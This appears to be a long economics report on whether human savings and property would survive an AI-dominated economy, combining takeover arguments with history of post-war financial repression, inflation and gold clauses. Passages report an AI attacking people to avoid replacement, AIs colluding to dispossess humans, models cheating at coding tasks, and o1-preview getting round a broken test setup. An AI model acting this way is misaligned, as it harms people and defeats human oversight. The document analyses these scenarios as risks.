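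Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse problem, in which human governments might tax AIs so heavily that the AIs' property rights became worthless. They reply that few governments treat foreign companies or immigrants this way, even though neither group has full political rights, because extortionate taxes would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. This is a reason to expect moderate taxes on productive outsiders, but it offers less protection to people who produce nothing, and none against a rate as low as 2%. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. If AIs did vote and greatly outnumbered people, they could impose such a loss through ordinary legislation.

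Something close to this test has already happened with human workers, most of whom expect to grow old and live partly on savings. They can be more certain of this than an AI can be of becoming obsolete, yet that expectation did not lead voters to stop the negative real interest rates that Reinhart and Sbrancia found in the decades after 1945. Many voters may not have noticed inflation eroding their deposits, though, and AIs probably would.

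The best hope for human savers may be that retired AIs would be rich. If AIs came to own most property, retired AIs might hold most of the passive wealth, and they would have far more money and skill than human pensioners to resist a loss of 2% a year. People who held the same bonds and shares would benefit without having to organise. But the AIs would first try to avoid the loss themselves. If they could move their savings into private companies or computing power while people stayed in deposits and pension funds, people would bear most of the loss from a policy that applied equally to everyone, and the retired AIs would have little reason to oppose the policy.

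## The view that human property will be confiscated or ignored

Millidge and Assadi disagree about how much people would keep, but both assume that legal title would still have some force. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, calls it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive indefinitely alongside superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He was replying to an essay by Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel on how unequally people would share an automated economy, and he asks why people would own it at all. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, comparing reliance on human title to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

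If they are right, pensioners who worry about inflation and share dilution are worrying about the wrong thing.

### The power behind a title

For most assets, ownership means that a government or company keeps a record with the owner's name in it. The record has value because a state can notice when someone violates the owner's rights, has the force to stop them and is willing to use it. Most economic models assume such a state. Anyone who assumes that property will be stable is therefore also assuming something about who will govern. Titles lost most of their value when communist and colonial governments decided to disregard them.

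Jan Kulveit, the gradual disempowerment paper's first author, applies this to AI. In Mowshowitz's summary of the argument, people's shares of capital and of any useful capacity for violence would fall to zero. Their threats would stop working, and they would then lose control of the state. On Kulveit's account, human political power depends on human economic power, whereas Millidge expects political power to last longer.

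*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy without property titles, in which stronger agents take what weaker ones have. The economy reaches equilibrium when no agent wants anything that a weaker agent has, so weak agents keep only what no stronger agent wants. Several standard results about competitive markets still hold. Later work on similar models finds that property can become secure without any law, because some agents who seize wealth also deter others from seizing it. For human property to be secure in this way, an agent of this kind would need a reason to protect it.

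Legal ownership depends on power, but that doesn't tell us whether powerful agents will take people's property. Armies could rob almost any pensioner today, but mostly they don't. AIs could dispossess people by force or by agreeing on a rule that excludes them, and whoever controls the government could do it with a tax.

### Takeover by force

In the simplest case, one AI system, or a group working together, takes control of the world and everything in it. Salib and Goldstein think today's law makes violent conflict likely because it gives AIs no rights. A LessWrong essay mocks the hope of exchanging AI shares for galaxies and compares human owners to the Aztecs, whose gold did not protect them from Spain.

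Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that a superintelligence would need a reason to leave Earth its sunlight, even if doing so reduced its income very little. The essay is a response to the common objection that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence could easily leave people alone. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap for Earth would give up that fraction of its income. The businessman Bernard Arnault, with $170 billion, does not give $77 to everyone who would like it, though $77 is about the same fraction of his wealth.

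Yudkowsky also expects AIs to want a great deal, because companies train them to be persistent. In one security test, OpenAI's o1-preview model was supposed to break into a server, but the server had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test's setup, launched a new copy of the server and made it print the answer. This behavior is good evidence that the model persists at a given task, but weak evidence that an AI would want ever more resources for their own sake.

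An AI might also attack people for reasons unrelated to their property. The LessWrong essay points out that people might later replace the AI with another one. Removing that threat could be worthwhile to the AI even if everything people owned were worthless to it. In that case, no choice of investments would protect anyone.

### A rule that leaves people out

AIs could take human property without overthrowing the legal system if they could agree on whose property counted. Mowshowitz thinks AIs would struggle to do business without owning property, and that once they could own it they would end up with all the capital, even if everyone respected human property rights. If people were not losing their wealth fast enough, he expects AIs would coordinate to take it while respecting each other's property. He says this has often happened to wealthy groups with little power, but gives no examples.

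*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a fuller argument. It challenges the idea, central to Assadi's case, that each AI would fear being the next to lose its property. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from his hen does not conclude that the farmer steals from people, and AIs might see taking property from humans the same way. AIs might also have unusually good reasons to trust one another, because two of them could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a third AI to represent them both. People could not take part in such deals because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

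This is a harder problem for Assadi than Filan's suggestion that AIs might rob only the unproductive. An AI that helped to rob the unproductive might later become unproductive itself, but it would never become human, so Assadi's example of AIs that keep overtaking one another gives them no reason to oppose a rule that targets owners for being human. His remaining defence is that AIs could deceive each other and break promises. Whether they could depends on how well they could inspect each other's minds, which nobody knows.

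A LessWrong commenter gave three reasons why young people don't kill the retired and share out their savings: they expect to retire themselves, they care about their parents, and old people have power that would be hard to overthrow. The commenter thought that only the last reason might hold between AIs and people, and that it would not hold for long.

Even so, a rule against human owners might be hard to apply. Suppose people own 40% of a company and AIs own the rest, and the company owes money to a bank where both have deposits. If the AIs cancelled the human claims, they would have to decide who got what the humans had owned, and AIs that expected to lose from the decision might resist. No AIs would have a similar reason to defend someone who owned a house outright.

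### Taxation and who controls it

Mowshowitz describes aggressive wealth taxes as the "nice" way of not respecting private property. If voters kept real control while inequality became extreme, he would expect massive redistribution, possibly including confiscation of the largest fortunes. If they lost control, the outcome would depend on who had it, and he presumes that would be the AIs.

A tax can take all the income from an asset without changing who owns it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) considers an economy in which AI does all the essential work and the government taxes income from capital at close to 100%, then pays the money out equally. The same few people would still own the capital, but everyone would have nearly the same income. Most passive owners would gain, since wealth is so concentrated that most people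 own less than the average. But if AIs controlled the government, they could collect the same tax and pay people nothing.

The LessWrong commenter who made the point about retirement also suggested that AIs could vote to tax land and other property at rates people could not afford. Such a rate might apply equally to everyone and still force people to sell, because only a very productive user of the property could pay it.

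So far, voters who do have control have been reluctant to tax large fortunes. California voters rejected a one-time tax of 5% on most of billionaires' wealth (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times what supporters spent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). The $378 million is about what the tax would have taken from one $7.6 billion fortune. Voters also passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact in future (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*).

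Money may not have decided the vote, since opponents also argued that the tax would drive rich people out of the state. Californians might also vote differently if most of them had no wages. But the campaign shows that very rich owners can defend themselves by spending far less than they stand to lose. If AIs held most of the wealth, they could use the same methods to stop people from taxing them.

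### How economists handle the possibility

In one of the scenarios Growiec and colleagues describe, AI systems own capital but respect what people own, and the human and AI economies grow side by side. People's share of capital gradually vanishes, much as Millidge expects. In another, the two economies come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and the AIs take all physical capital. The AIs then decide how much income people receive, possibly none.

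The paper then assumes that people avoid this outcome, and the rest of its analysis compares policies such as a universal basic income, shared ownership of capital, and taxes on robots and computing power. The assumption is reasonable in a paper about tax policy because, as the paper acknowledges, no tax policy would matter after a takeover. But it means the paper provides no estimate of how likely a saver's property is to survive.

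Other economic models often leave this assumption unstated. A LessWrong essay on the economics of advanced AI illustrates the danger with a model that needs ten assumptions to hold, each with a 60% chance of being right. The model would apply in only 0.6% of cases. That figure is too low because it treats the assumptions as independent. If people still controlled the government, for example, courts would probably still enforce their property titles.

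### If existing elites stay in place

One participant in the discussion of the LessWrong essay about galaxies defended the survival of property as one of many possible outcomes. AI companies already write specifications for how their models should treat users and what they should refuse, and train the models to follow them. The participant imagined that this approach would keep working as AI became superintelligent. In that scenario, a chief executive who secretly wanted the AI to serve only him would have to get the change past the company's safety researchers, its shareholders and the government, and might go to prison for trying.

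The AI would therefore keep serving its users and obeying the law. Company owners and politicians would ask it how to get through the transition safely. Money and ownership would carry over because few of these owners and politicians would want to abolish a system that had made them rich, and nobody else would have time to organise a revolution.

Another participant objected that current models cheat at programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed their specifications. The defender accepted that no existing method was fully reliable, but saw no reason to think this one was less likely to work than the others. A second objection was that a chief executive could fill the important posts with loyal people, as Stalin did. The defender replied that OpenAI's earlier safety teams had criticised their chief executive, left and founded competitors, which suggests they were not very loyal.

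A more serious objection for passive owners is that the existing elite might keep control without honouring anyone else's shares. One commenter argued that a group that had seized control of a superintelligence would more naturally divide the gains equally among its members than by shareholding. Another pointed out that most shareholders would have no direct influence on the AI's values during the transition. Even if the group kept the share register because its members owned shares too, it could issue itself more shares.

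The defence is also modest. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* describes the worlds in which a few rich people capture the future as a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and plenty for everyone. The same blog's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* expresses doubt that benevolent AIs would level out wealth, because companies would first have to let them use their own moral judgement. In these worlds, present fortunes might survive partly because AIs followed instructions.

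### What a taker would gain from seizure

People who expect confiscation and think erosion is the wrong worry have to show that a taker with overwhelming power would gain more by seizing property openly than by leaving titles alone. Power makes both seizure and its alternatives easier. The LessWrong essay about galaxies says that an advanced AI could surely get people to sign away their property in a legally binding way. Such an AI would have little need to confiscate anything.

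A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose people own property worth V, and each year a taker can collect a fraction r of what remains, through low interest rates, new shares or taxes. Waiting has a cost, d. This is the extra annual return the taker could earn by holding the property itself, plus the fraction that the owners spend each year. Then

**value of erosion to the taker today = V × r ÷ (r + d)**

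Seizure gives the taker the property's full value, V, at once, minus the cost of any fighting, disruption and lost trust. If erosion instead transfers r = 2% of the remaining property each year, and the taker discounts future gains at d = 5% a year, erosion is worth about 29% of V to the taker. Seizure is then better unless it costs more than 71% of V. If d is only 0.5%, erosion is worth 80% of V, and seizure is worse once it costs more than 20% of V.

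Index-fund investors might be close to the second case. AIs would already be running the companies, so cancelling people's shares would not make the companies more productive. The taker would mainly gain what the shareholders would have spent, which could be a small fraction of their wealth if they had become very rich. Land and energy that people use themselves are more tempting to take. A house and garden produce nothing for an AI that wants the site for a data centre, so d is high.

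Yudkowsky's sunlight figure can also support leaving people alone. If everything people had was worth 4.5 parts in ten billion of an AI's income, a one-in-two-billion chance of losing everything while trying to take it would cancel the gain. This protects people only if they or other AIs pose at least that much risk. It would not stop an AI that attacked because it feared people would switch it off.

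## How much inflation and capped interest rates take from savers

Governments can take value from savers without seizing their property, as the United States and Britain did after the Second World War. In 1946 the United States government owed more than the country produced in a year, and Britain's government owed more than twice what Britain produced. Within three decades both debts had fallen by more than half relative to national output. Part of the fall came from growth and taxes. The rest came from savers, who still owned their bonds and deposits but lost real value on them or earned less than an open market would have paid.

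### What a fixed promise is worth

A government bond promises fixed sums of money on fixed dates. Suppose a saver lends $1,000 at 2.5% while prices rise by 6% a year, and she puts every interest payment into more of the same bonds. After ten years she has $1,280, but prices have risen by 79%, so her money buys what $715 bought at the start. In general,

**share of real value kept after n years = ((1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + inflation))ⁿ**

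which here comes to about 71%.

The borrower gains the $285 that the saver loses. Wages, profits and sales tend to rise with prices, and so do the taxes a government collects on them. If tax receipts rise as fast as prices, repaying $1,280 in the tenth year is no harder for the government than repaying $715 would have been at the start. A family with a fixed-rate mortgage gains at its lender's expense in the same way.

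Retirees who spend their interest lose more of their capital than savers who reinvest it. Their tenth interest payment of $25 buys only what $14 once bought, and the $1,000 principal repaid with it buys what $558 once bought.

Forgone interest makes the loss larger. If an open market would have paid 2% above inflation, the saver would have ended with the equivalent of $1,219 by reinvesting her interest, so she has lost $504.

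### What happens to the government's debt

Governments repay debt out of taxes on national output, so economists track debt as a share of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year. Acalin and Ball (2023), in *Did the U.S. Really Grow Out of Its World War II Debt?*, use a standard equation for this ratio:

**debt ratio this year = debt ratio last year × (1 + i) ÷ (1 + z) − p**

Here i is the average interest rate on the debt, z is the growth rate of GDP in money terms, and p is the primary surplus, meaning taxes minus all spending except interest, as a share of GDP. Growth in money terms is roughly inflation plus real growth. Subtracting inflation from both i and z gives a simpler version:

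**change in debt ratio ≈ last year's ratio × (r − g) − p**

In this version, r is the real interest rate and g is real growth. Inflation has no effect as long as nominal interest rates keep up with it. When they lag behind, r falls, which lowers the debt ratio.

If a government with debt of 100% of GDP and no primary surplus pays 2.5% interest while prices rise by 6% and the economy grows by 3%, its debt falls to 93.9% of GDP in a year. Inflation in excess of the interest rate accounts for a little over half of that fall, and growth for the rest. If the government had to pay 9% interest, its debt would end the year at 99.8% of GDP. The difference of about 6% of GDP is interest that bondholders would otherwise have received.

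### Surprise and compulsion

Reinhart and Sbrancia separate the effect of unexpected inflation from that of financial repression with an equation that simplifies to this:

**saver's yearly loss ≈ (market rate − rate paid) + (actual inflation − expected inflation)**

The gap between the market rate and the rate paid measures financial repression. The gap between actual and expected inflation measures surprise.

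Unexpected inflation mainly hurts people who have lent for a long time. Suppose lenders expect 1% inflation and want to earn 2% above it, so they buy twenty-year bonds that pay 3%. If inflation then settles at 6%, their return after inflation is five percentage points a year lower than they expected until the bonds mature. Someone who lent for three months loses for only three months and then asks for 8% on the next loan. Acalin and Ball therefore assume that surprise inflation took nothing from holders of US Treasury bills, most of which the government repays within about 90 days.

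A ceiling on interest rates stops short-term lenders from protecting themselves against inflation by relending at higher rates. If no borrower may pay more than 2.5% and capital controls keep money in the country, a three-month lender loses as much each year as a twenty-year lender, even if both knew that inflation would be 6%.

The United States had such a ceiling from 1942 to 1951. At the Treasury's request, the Federal Reserve capped yields at rates from 0.375% on Treasury bills to 2.5% on the longest bonds, and enforced the caps by offering to buy any quantity at those yields. Wartime price controls held inflation down until Congress let them lapse in June 1946. Over the next five fiscal years, inflation averaged 7.1% and reached 18.3% in one year. The caps ended in March 1951, but many of the wartime bonds still had ten or twenty years to run, so their holders kept losing value long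 afterwards.

Officials knew what they were doing to savers, at least by the end of the rate cap. In 1951 the Treasury offered holders of 2.5% bonds a swap into new bonds that paid 2.75%, lasted more than 29 years and could not be resold. William McChesney Martin, the Treasury official who presented the plan to the Federal Reserve and then ran the Federal Reserve for nineteen years, said that some people would call it a "trick issue" and agreed that it was one.

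### Twelve countries from 1945 to 1980

Reinhart and Sbrancia measured how much governments gained in twelve countries. Seven ended the war with large debts: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Belgium and Australia. The other five were Sweden, Ireland, Argentina, India and South Africa. Governments pay different interest rates on different debts, so Reinhart and Sbrancia rebuilt each country's debt year by year, mostly from old official publications. They recorded how much the government owed on each kind of bond, bill and bank loan, averaged the interest rates weighted by the size of each debt, and adjusted the result for consumer price inflation.

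They call any year in which this real rate was negative a liquidation year, because inflation reduced the debt's real value faster than interest added to it. They calculate the government's gain, or liquidation effect, by multiplying the size of the negative real rate by the government's domestic debt. For example, a real rate of minus 3% on domestic debt of 80% of GDP gives the government a gain of 2.4% of GDP.

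This measure leaves out years when savers earned a positive real return but less than a free market would have paid. Reinhart and Sbrancia therefore also compared the rate each government paid in every year with assumed market rates of 1%, 2% and 3% above inflation. By this broader measure, governments saved about 1% to 5% of GDP a year. The table gives their results for six of the countries.

| | Years with a negative real rate | Average real rate | Government's yearly saving, % of GDP |
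|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 94% | −21.5% | 3.1–3.5 |
| United Kingdom | 67% | −1.7% | 2.9–5.3 |
| Italy | 56% | −4.6% | 1.9–2.4 |
| United States | 50% | −0.3% | 1.0–2.1 |
| Australia | 44% | −1.2% | 1.2–2.2 |
| South Africa | 39% | −0.4% | 0.7–1.6 |

At these average real rates, someone who held a cross-section of American government debt for 36 years and reinvested the interest would have kept roughly 90% of their money's purchasing power. The same strategy would have preserved a little over half in Britain and practically nothing in Argentina.

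Most of what American savers lost was therefore interest they were never paid. If the market rate would have been 2% above inflation, the American saver ended the period with about 44% of what she would otherwise have had, and the British saver with about 26%. But nobody knows what the market rate would have been, because nearly every country had similar controls, leaving no free market for comparison. The estimated saving to the US government doubles when the assumed market rate rises from 1% to 3%.

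The figures probably understate what savers lost. They leave out income tax, which many savers paid on their interest even when the interest didn't cover their losses to inflation. They also rely on official price indexes, which missed some of the inflation during and after the war because of price controls. Bank depositors generally did worse than bondholders. In the wider group of advanced economies that Reinhart and Sbrancia examined, real deposit rates were negative about 60% of the time.

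The gains came mostly in two periods. In the seven countries with large war debts, the liquidation effect averaged 6.8% of GDP a year from 1945 to 1956, when debts were at their highest. It fell to 0.2% from 1957 to 1968 and rose to 1.0% from 1969 to 1980. Savers in Britain faced negative real rates in eleven of the twelve years from 1945 to 1956, but in only three of the next twelve.

A government can collect only so much this way, as Argentina's case shows. Real rates there averaged minus 21.5%, against minus 1.7% in Britain, yet in the years when real rates were negative the two governments gained about the same share of GDP. Domestic savers had stopped lending to the Argentine state. They held nearly all its debt at the end of the war but less than half by the early 1980s, and the government could not inflate away its foreign-currency debt. A government that wants to collect for decades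 does better with a loss small enough for savers to tolerate.

The loss of 2% a year that AIs far from retirement might support therefore has a precedent. For more than a generation, American bondholders lost about that much each year relative to a market rate of 2%, and British bondholders lost nearly twice as much.

### Why the published figures differ

Reinhart and Sbrancia's estimates of governments' yearly gain differ between versions of their paper. The March 2011 version put it at 3–4% of GDP for the United States and Britain and around 5% for Australia and Italy. The November 2011 version put it at 2.3% for the United States, 3.0% for Britain, 3.3% for Australia and 1.6% for Italy. The version published in 2015 gives a headline range of 1–5% for the whole group.

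Much of the difference comes from a change in what they measured. Both 2011 drafts report the liquidation effect, while the later range is the saving compared with an assumed market rate. They also added France and Japan, which increased the group from ten countries to twelve.

According to the later drafts, the liquidation effect of roughly 2% of GDP for the United States is an average over liquidation years alone. Only half the years qualified, so the average over the whole period is about 1% a year, which matches the bottom of the range in the table.

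None of this explains why the estimates fell so much during 2011. The most likely cause is revised data, since the country tables kept changing afterwards. Italy's worst year, for instance, changed from 1947, at minus 27.6%, to 1945, at minus 56.8%, partly because the later table starts a year earlier. The years just after the war are hard to measure and strongly affect the estimates, so the estimates are a better guide to rough size than to exact percentages.

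### Was it really repression?

Two economists who discussed the paper at a conference in June 2011 accepted that real rates had been low but doubted that repression was the whole reason. One of them, Alan Taylor, objected that Reinhart and Sbrancia counted the years in which inflation hurt savers and ignored the years in which unusually low inflation helped them. Later drafts largely meet this objection, because the broader measure covers every year and subtracts savers' gains in years when they did better than the assumed market rate.

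Taylor also suggests, more plausibly, that frightened investors will accept a negative return for safety, just as people pay a yearly fee for a safe deposit box. The late 1940s followed a depression and a world war, and the 1970s brought oil shocks, wars and the collapse of fixed exchange rates. If savers were willing to pay for safety, the free-market rate might have been near or below zero, and governments would have taken much less than the table implies.

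Fear cannot explain the American figures for the 1940s, because the Federal Reserve had announced the ceiling and was buying bonds to enforce it. Fear and error are better explanations for the 1970s. Taylor pointed out that government debts were near record lows early in that decade, so governments had little reason to inflate them away. The usual explanation is that central banks lost control of inflation by mistake. Depositors may have lost as much in 1975 as in 1947, even if nobody planned the later losses.

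Weak competition among banks may also have kept deposit rates low after the war. Taylor thought it might explain why banks paid depositors so much less than the government paid on its bills. If so, part of what depositors lost went to bank shareholders rather than to the state.

Ignazio Visco of the Bank of Italy noted that the paper did not test whether regulation had caused the low rates, and Italy's experience suggests that unexpected inflation was often more important than regulation. A burst of it in 1946 and 1947 cut the country's debt to less than 30% of GDP. Between 1950 and 1972, Italian bondholders earned an average of about 1.5% above inflation. From 1973 to 1982, they lost about 6.5% a year after inflation, while inflation ran about four percentage points a year above the expectations people reported in surveys. That gap would account for more than half of the loss.

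Reinhart and Sbrancia reach a different conclusion for the twelve countries together. They estimated expected inflation and found that actual inflation came as a surprise in only 15–28% of liquidation years. But their main test counted inflation as a surprise only when it was at least two standard errors above the estimate, which excluded smaller surprises that can add up to a large loss on a long bond. They got a similar result with a looser definition, though they make an exception for the 1970s.

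### How much of America's debt savers paid off

US public debt fell from 106% of GDP in 1946 to 23% in 1974, a drop many economists have credited to growth. Acalin and Ball asked what would have happened if the government had run no primary surpluses and had paid the interest that informed lenders would have demanded.

They needed to know when the government had issued each part of its debt, because lenders in 1950 and 1965 had different expectations of inflation in 1970. For debt issued under the wartime ceiling, they substituted the real rates that lenders obtained in the decade after the ceiling ended, from 1.7% on one-year debt to 2.7% on thirty-year debt. For later debt, they used surveys of forecasters to find how much of each year's inflation was unexpected, and added that amount to the interest rate.

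| | Debt ratio in 1974 |
|---|---|
| What happened | 23% |
| Without primary surpluses | 40% |
| Without the ceiling or surprise inflation | 51% |
| Without any of these | 74% |

Growth thus explains only 32 of the 83 percentage points by which the ratio fell. Taxpayers contributed through the surpluses, but bondholders contributed more. Much of the bondholders' contribution came by 1951, when the ratio was more than 20 points lower than it would have been with undistorted interest rates.

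Acalin and Ball also added up the effect of the distorted rates on the debt that existed each year, which came to 36% of GDP over 28 years, or about 1.3% of GDP a year. That falls within Reinhart and Sbrancia's range of 1.0–2.1% for the United States, even though the two studies cover different years and use different assumptions about free-market interest rates. This agreement is a good reason to believe the true figure is in the lower part of that range.

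The estimate does not show how much of the loss came from financial repression. Surveys of inflation expectations began only in 1947, so Acalin and Ball could not separate the effect of the wartime ceiling from that of unexpected inflation. They also left out Regulation Q's limits on bank interest because they could not measure how much these lowered the government's borrowing costs. The main figures are unchanged in the journal version, published in 2026.

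A cruder comparison, from Britain, points to the same conclusion. British debt was about 260% of GDP after the Napoleonic Wars, and the country took forty years to reduce it to around 100%, while prices were stable and capital moved freely. After 1947, Britain achieved a similar reduction in twenty years. Real growth averaged about 2.5% a year in both periods, so faster growth cannot explain the quicker reduction.

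### Who loses and who gains

Every dollar that inflation takes from a lender goes to a borrower, so who loses depends on who has lent to whom. *Inflation and the Redistribution of Nominal Wealth* (Doepke and Schneider, 2006) traces these debts through the US economy and estimates the effects of inflation running five percentage points above expectations for ten years, roughly as it did in the 1970s.

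With the debts that existed in 1989, rich and elderly households would have lost between 5.7% and 15.2% of GDP, depending on how quickly people adjusted to the inflation. The richest tenth of households would have borne about two-thirds of this loss. Middle-class people under 45 would have received about three-quarters of the gains among households, mostly because they had fixed-rate mortgages. For some of these groups, the gain would have been worth up to 45% of their average wealth. The government would have gained between 5.2% and 13.0% of GDP.

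Savers' losses depend on how they save as well as how much. If markets come to expect inflation after it has begun, interest on short-term deposits can rise, but holders of long bonds keep earning the old rate. Poor and middle-class households kept most of their money claims in short-term deposits, while the rich and foreigners held more long-term bonds. Gradual inflation is therefore harder on the rich if banks are free to raise deposit rates, but a ceiling on those rates removes the small saver's advantage. Reinhart and Sbrancia acknowledge that economists still know little about how financial repression redistributes wealth.

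Index-fund investors have some protection from inflation because companies are borrowers too. The household from the start of this report has $100,000 in a deposit and $200,000 in an index fund. If the companies in the fund owe 30 cents, net of what others owe them, for every dollar their shares are worth, the household has lent $100,000 through its bank but owes $60,000 through its shares, which leaves $40,000 exposed to inflation. Ten years of inflation five percentage points higher than expected would cost it about $15,000 if interest rates never adjusted, instead of $39,000 on the deposit alone. This calculation follows Doepke and Schneider in assuming that share prices fully reflect what companies gain when inflation reduces the real value of their debt.

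Pensioners may be worse off than the estimates imply. Doepke and Schneider assume that the employer or government running a traditional pension scheme bears the inflation risk, so they count the scheme's assets as belonging to that sponsor. But a retiree whose pension does not rise with prices bears that risk herself.

The government could also give its gain back, for example through lower taxes or higher social security payments. Doepke and Schneider leave this out because it depends on policy. For an elderly saver, it could determine whether ten years of inflation did serious harm or only a little.

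By 2001, foreigners had bought so much American debt that they would have lost between 4.8% and 7.7% of GDP in the same experiment. Elderly Americans would have lost between a third and a half less than in 1989. Inflation had become a way for Americans as a group to take wealth from foreigners, who had no vote in the United States.

People who lived off their savings in an AI-run economy could end up in the position of those foreigners. Today, much of what old savers lose goes to younger people with mortgages, some of them the savers' own children. Few people without wages could get a mortgage, so in an economy without human work the main borrowers would probably be companies and governments. Human shareholders would recover part of the loss from the companies, but the rest would come back only if the government chose to return it.

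### Whether repression could return

Reinhart and Sbrancia judged that financial repression had begun to return by 2013. The average real interest rate on Treasury bills in advanced economies was minus 1.6% from 1945 to 1980, plus 3.0% from 1981 to 2007, and about minus 0.5% from 2008 to 2012. They also list measures that steered savings into government debt. Spain's social security reserve fund, for example, held half its portfolio in Spanish government bonds in 2007 and 97.5% after 2012. France switched a €37 billion pension reserve from long-term investing to buying short-term French government bonds.

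Taylor instead attributed the low rates after 2008 mainly to frightened investors, and saw a good case for making banks hold more safe assets after a financial crisis. It is hard to tell this kind of caution from financial repression because the same rule can make banks safer and make them lend to the government. Visco doubted that governments could repeat the post-war policy while capital moved so freely between countries.

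*Dealing with Debt*, by Carmen Reinhart, Vincent Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, examines 70 large reductions in public debt in 22 advanced economies between 1800 and 2014. It finds that governments used unorthodox methods, including financial repression and inflation, far more than many observers remember, which is a reason not to rule out their use in the future.

The US debt ratio was back to 97% in 2022, close to its post-war peak. Writing in 2023, Acalin and Ball thought inflation and capped yields were unlikely to bring it down again, because American policymakers were not considering another ceiling on bond yields and the Federal Reserve seemed determined to reduce inflation. They expected a large reduction in the debt ratio to require primary surpluses, which they also thought unlikely. If they are right on both counts, the debt will keep growing, and so will the amount the government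 could save by capping yields.

Surprise inflation would also raise less for governments than it used to. In 1951 the average dollar of US government debt had been outstanding for 4.4 years, compared with 2.2 years in 2022. Lenders can now demand higher interest sooner, and some hold bonds whose payments rise with prices. The inflation of 2021 and 2022 still reduced the American debt ratio, but governments would probably have to keep interest rates from rising to take as much from savers as they did after 1945.

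Savers cannot tell whether that is happening by checking only that their interest exceeds inflation. American government debt paid a positive real rate in ten of the twelve years from 1957 to 1968, while Regulation Q limited what banks could offer. In a fast-growing AI economy, the forgone interest could be very large. If the market rate were 10% above inflation and a ceiling kept savers' returns equal to inflation, they would keep their purchasing power, but after ten years they would have only 39% of what they would have had at the market rate.

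## Whether savers can protect themselves through contracts, courts or moving money abroad

Savers who fear inflation or an interest ceiling can try to protect themselves by lending only to borrowers who promise to repay in something with a steadier value than money, suing borrowers who repay in money that has lost its value, or moving their savings abroad beforehand.

### Promises to pay in gold

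Before 1933 many American bonds had a gold clause, under which the borrower promised to pay in gold coin of a fixed weight. If the government later put less gold in the dollar, the lender could demand more dollars. Congress cancelled these clauses on 5 June 1933, in a resolution declaring them "against public policy". Debtors could now repay dollar for dollar in ordinary currency. The government had already called in most privately held gold coins, and early in 1934 it cut the gold content of the dollar from 25.8 grains to about 15.2. Under the clause, a lender owed 1,000 old dollars should have received 1,693 new ones.

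One creditor, Norman, had $22.50 of interest due on a railway bond and asked for $38.10. In February 1935 the Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four, holding that private contracts cannot limit Congress's power over money. Many companies had borrowed with gold clauses, and a ruling for Norman would have raised those debts by 69%. New York securities surged after the decision, according to a press report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive.

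John Perry had a better case, because his borrower was the government itself. He held a $10,000 Liberty Bond, which the United States had sold to pay for the First World War, and he wanted $16,931. He estimated that government bonds with the same promise totaled $18 billion. On his reading, their holders were owed about $12.5 billion extra, roughly a sixth of national output in 1935.

In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Congress could not cancel its own promise to repay in gold, since a pledge that the borrower may withdraw at will is worth nothing. But Perry received only the face value, because the Court reasoned that a creditor can recover only what he has lost. Congress had lawfully banned the export of gold and restricted its sale at home, so Perry could have used gold coins only as ordinary money. His loss therefore depended on whether a dollar bought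 less than before, and he had not tried to show that it did. The Court concluded that paying him the extra 69 cents per dollar he claimed would be an "unjustified enrichment".

Perry's buying power had held up. Consumer prices were about 10% lower in 1935 than in 1918, when the government issued his bond. But the argument is dangerous for anyone who relies on a contract. The gold clause would have been worth the extra 69 cents only to someone who could take the gold abroad, and the government that broke the clause had also wiped out the damages by banning gold exports.

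Justice McReynolds wrote for the four dissenters in the *Gold Clause Cases* that the measures would bring about "confiscation of property rights and repudiation of national obligations". When the Treasury later called in some gold bonds for early repayment, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that they had fallen due on the date in the notice. Interest stopped on that date, so holders who refused paper dollars and held out for gold earned nothing while they waited.

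### Bonds that follow a price index

Savers today can buy indexed bonds, which tie repayment to consumer prices instead of gold. Britain began selling them in 1981 and the United States in 1997. If a saver buys a $1,000 indexed bond that pays 1% and prices rise by 50%, the government owes her $1,500 and pays $15 a year in interest.

An inflation-indexed bond protects against surprise inflation, but not against a low real interest rate. In 2021 ten-year American indexed bonds yielded about 1% less than inflation, so a buyer who held one to maturity would lose about 10% of her purchasing power. A holder who has to sell early may also lose money if real interest rates have risen. When they rose sharply in 2022, American indexed bonds lost about 12% of their market value, even though inflation was high.

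Tax also weakens the protection, because the United States taxes the increase in principal as income. If inflation is 10%, a saver who earns 1% above inflation and pays tax at 30% loses about 2% a year in real terms.

The borrower usually also controls the index. Britain's index-linked government bonds follow the Retail Prices Index, which statisticians consider flawed. It has tended to rise about one percentage point a year faster than the newer index whose method it will adopt in 2030. Bondholders will receive no compensation, and three large pension schemes that challenged the decision lost in the High Court in 2022. A difference of one point a year leaves a bondholder with about 18% less after twenty years. The change is statistically defensible because the old method probably overstated inflation, but investors had paid for bonds that followed it.

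Argentina's government went much further in early 2007, when it replaced the officials who compiled the consumer price index. At the time, it owed large sums on peso bonds tied to that index. Official inflation then stayed near 10% or below for several years, while the economist Alberto Cavallo, using prices from supermarket websites, found a rate about three times as high. If the official rate is 8% and prices really rise by 20%, an indexed bond loses about a third of its real value in four years, not counting interest, even if the bondholder receives every payment on time and in full. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for its statistics in 2013, but the censure did not compensate bondholders.

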